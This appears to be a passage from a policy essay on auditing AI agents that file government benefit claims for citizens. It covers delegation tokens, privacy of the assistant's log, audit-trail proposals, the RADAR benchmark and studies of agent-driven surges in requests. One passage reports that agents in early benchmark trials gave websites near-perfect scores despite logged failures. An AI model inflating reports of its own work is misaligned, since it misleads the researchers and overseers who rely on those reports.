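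With these tokens, an auditor could count the cases that agents filed, confirm that each had a valid mandate and look for requests the authority accepted after a citizen had withdrawn the mandate. She still couldn't tell where the 1,450 euros came from or whether Ms Lind agreed with the assistant's calculation, because a token proves only that Ms Lind let the assistant apply.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, already forbids anyone to use another person's sign-in details, including through software. When a tax program needs a user's permission, the user signs in to HMRC directly, and the program receives a token without seeing the password. An auditor of a similar service could check whether it offers such a route for the tasks people give their agents. If it doesn't, many people will probably share their passwords, and the records will wrongly show that they acted themselves.

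Chains of agents are harder to audit. Ms Lind's assistant might hand the tenancy questions to a second agent, which calls a third. According to *AI Identity*, no standard ready for everyday use lets every service along the way trace the permission back to her. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard that covers such chains.

The scheme also poses a privacy risk, which South and colleagues acknowledge. The identity provider handles every sign-in, so it could compile a list of every service Ms Lind's agent visits. If the state runs the login service, the state would hold that list. Using a different pseudonym for each service would reduce the risk. Ms Lind could instead hold her own digital credential that reveals only the facts a service needs, but the software for withdrawing and renewing such credentials is less mature.

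### Whether an oversight body should see the citizen's own log

Suppose the authority accuses Ms Lind of hiding a second adult in her home, and she replies that she told her assistant about him but it left him off the form. The authority holds nothing that could show whether she is telling the truth, but the assistant's log could. Public money is at stake, and if such logs were always secret, people could blame their software for any false statement. The log might also reveal a fault that affects thousands of the company's other customers.

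But the log may also contain everything she asked while preparing her claim. She might have typed, "My brother sleeps here three nights a week. Do I have to mention him?" Someone trying to follow the rules could sensibly ask that, but an investigator could read it as the start of a fraud. The authority she is in dispute with is part of the same state that wants the log. If people expect officials to read such questions, they will stop asking them and make more mistakes. This would mostly hurt people who can't afford a human adviser.

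The law has dealt with similar conflicts over human representatives, though the details vary between countries.

| Representative | What the state can usually obtain | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Documents filed for the client | Confidential legal advice, unless the client waives the protection or wanted help with a crime |
| Accountant | Filed returns and, in many countries, working papers on demand | Less than with a lawyer. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court declined to extend legal privilege to accountants' tax advice |
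| Holder of a power of attorney | Proof of the power and often accounts of how the holder used it | Usually no special protection for conversations |
| The citizen's own agent | What it filed, and possibly its log from the company | Probably no special protection, unless perhaps a lawyer directed its use |

An assistant can do the work of all three. It explains the law, calculates the income and signs in on Ms Lind's behalf, so copying the rule for any one of the three would protect too much or too little. South and colleagues describe a related uncertainty in the law of agency. A person can be bound by what her representative does if an outsider could reasonably believe she had authorised it, but nobody knows how courts will apply this rule to software that acts on its own.

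It is better to treat the agent's actions differently from its conversations with the citizen. HMRC's rules for human tax agents already work a little like this. Each agent signs in with their own credentials and needs the client's authorisation, so HMRC can see who acted without reading the agent's correspondence with the client. An oversight body should get the mandate, the submitted form and proof of the citizen's approval. The conversation should stay private unless the citizen relies on it or a court orders its disclosure on specific grounds.

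If Ms Lind does rely on the conversation, she shouldn't be able to pick only the lines that help her. An ombudsman or judge could read the surrounding messages and pass on only those that matter to the dispute. The same limits have to apply to the company, or an investigator could get the conversation from its servers without asking her.

The evidence from compulsory access may also be unreliable. If the agent runs on Ms Lind's laptop, she can edit the log, and dishonest applicants have the strongest reason to do so. To look for a fault that affects many customers, the auditor can test the assistant with fictitious applicants who have back pay, without reading real people's conversations.

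### Who is asking for a required audit trail

The offices of US secretaries of state keep business registers. A paper published by their association, NASS, urges states to move towards an audit trail for agents that file documents. In its main example, a business owner finds that an agent has replaced her company's officers without her approval. A separate record kept with each filing would show what the agent relied on, what it submitted and who approved it. The paper would require a tamper-evident log for high-risk filings and those that carry a fee.

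The author, Jacob Dale, is government affairs manager at Docusign, which sells electronic signatures and software for managing agreements. The paper recommends that an independent third party hold the records, a service that a company like Docusign would be well placed to sell. The paper also recommends keeping the model's internals private and leaving full legal liability with the person who files, both of which suit software vendors.

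The proposal still has merit because a record of approval would help solve the business owner's problem. But a benefit claim, unlike a company register, is not public, and a log of every "input" to Ms Lind's claim could include the question about her brother. For benefits, the required trail should cover the approval, the submission and the source of each figure on the form. It should also use an open format that free software can write, or people without a paid assistant will be unable to comply.

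### How far outside agents can get

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank-led benchmark, tested 166 countries in two ways. In the first test, four language models answered everyday questions about 20 public services, such as how to renew an ID. Two of the models then scored the answers on whether official sources supported them, how specific and thorough they were, and whether they were open about uncertainty. In the second test, agents tried to find out how to get a birth certificate and to reach the login page. Some agents read the page's code, and others worked from screenshots.

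On a ten-point scale, the answers scored a mean of 2.37 points higher than the agents' average. The gap was widest in Saudi Arabia and South Africa (5.12 each) and narrowest in Côte d'Ivoire (0.49). It was about 4.77 in the United Arab Emirates, where Abu Dhabi runs one of the most ambitious government agents. A state can therefore build its own agent and still be hard for other agents to reach. The UN's index of digital government explained 69% of the variation in the answers but only about a quarter of the variation in agents' success.

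The two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. The agents tried one service in each country and stopped at the login page, while most of Ms Lind's application would come after login. They also connected from one place in the United States, so a site that blocks foreign visitors would look like one that blocks agents.

The agents scored the websites, and another model checked the scores against the agents' logs. Until the researchers demanded more evidence, the agents in early trials gave 9 or 10 out of 10 even when their logs recorded serious failures. An auditor who repeats the test should therefore use the authority's server logs to measure success.

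Jordan and colleagues consider some barriers justified. Identity checks and payment pages are supposed to be difficult for strangers' software. There is much less reason to block agents from a public page that explains who qualifies. When an agent is blocked, the citizen may learn only that the task did not finish. The researchers suggest registers of certified agents and digital powers of attorney, with clear, automated reviews so that certification doesn't become a way to keep agents out.

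### What the evidence on agentic flooding shows

Governments also worry about the agents that do get through. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and strains a service. They searched 13 areas of government in 12 countries, using a language model for much of the collection. They kept 84 cases in 11 countries from 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that attributed the change to AI.

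Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. But most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

"Agentic" is too strong a word for these cases. In 87% of them, a chatbot wrote text, and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents operating government websites on their own. That may be partly because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a letter, while a short form looks the same whether a person or an agent completed it.

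The study can't show that AI caused the surges or how common they are. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. More recent reports fit the pattern but don't establish the cause. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to InternetUA. Kommersant (2026), citing the Guardian, quoted a Labour Party correspondence manager as saying AI had helped create half of the emails the party receives.

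A surge in requests does not prove abuse either. The housing authority wrongly refused 700 people, and only 84 of them asked for a review. If assistants had requested reviews for all 700, requests from this group would have risen more than eightfold, and every one would have been justified.

Schmitz and colleagues sort possible responses into those that suppress demand, such as fees, caps and blocks, and those that increase capacity, such as better forms, digital identity and AI tools for staff. Suppressing demand works faster but turns people away. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases, introducing AI tools in 21, added obstacles in 14 and small redesigns in 13. The researchers expect obstacles to contain most surges, but fear that unprepared governments will choose them because nothing else works quickly enough once a surge has begun.

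They recommend preparing by checking which services are exposed, connecting those services to digital identity, and finding out which responses the law allows. The most exposed services offer valuable rewards and have relied on difficult procedures to keep demand down. A housing allowance could easily be one of them.

### Testing fees, limits and blocks for fair access

Doing nothing favors some people over others. Parazzoli and Monge warn that when agents file at machine speed, the people with the most effective agents get most of an authority's attention. But each of the quick remedies can shut out people with good claims.

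| Measure | Who may lose access | What the auditor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | People with little money | Whether justified requests fall as much as unjustified ones |
| Rate limit | Users of shared connections, advice centres and commercial assistants | Who the system turned away, and whether they got through later |
| Block on automated access | People who depend on an agent because of disability, language or lack of time | Whether identical applicants succeed by hand and through an agent |

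To test a fee, the authority could charge 15 euros for a review but waive it for a random half of the people it refuses, provided the law allows this. Suppose the two equal groups give these results:

| | No fee | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | 1,000 | 600 |
| Justified requests | 500 | 300 |

The fee cut the workload by 40%, but half of the 400 people it deterred had a good case. The auditor should also compare the results by income. Refunding successful applicants would help only those who could pay upfront. Schmitz and colleagues point out that charging for a welfare application is illegal in many places.

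Engineers who set a rate limit are making policy, though they may not realise it. A cap of 20 submissions an hour from one internet address is probably enough for a household, but an advice centre could reach it by mid-morning on the last day for claims, and a commercial assistant that serves thousands of people from a few addresses could reach it within minutes. A limit for each identified claimant would stop one person from filing 500 requests without affecting the centre's other clients. Where rejected requests identify the claimant, the auditor can match them with later applications to find the people who never got through and contact them.

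To test how a service blocks agents, an auditor sends matched fictitious applicants through it by hand, through an agent with a valid delegation token, and through an agent without one. She repeats the test from inside and outside the country and records where each attempt stops. A well-designed block would tell the citizen that the site had stopped her agent, offer another way to apply, and keep the date of her first attempt.
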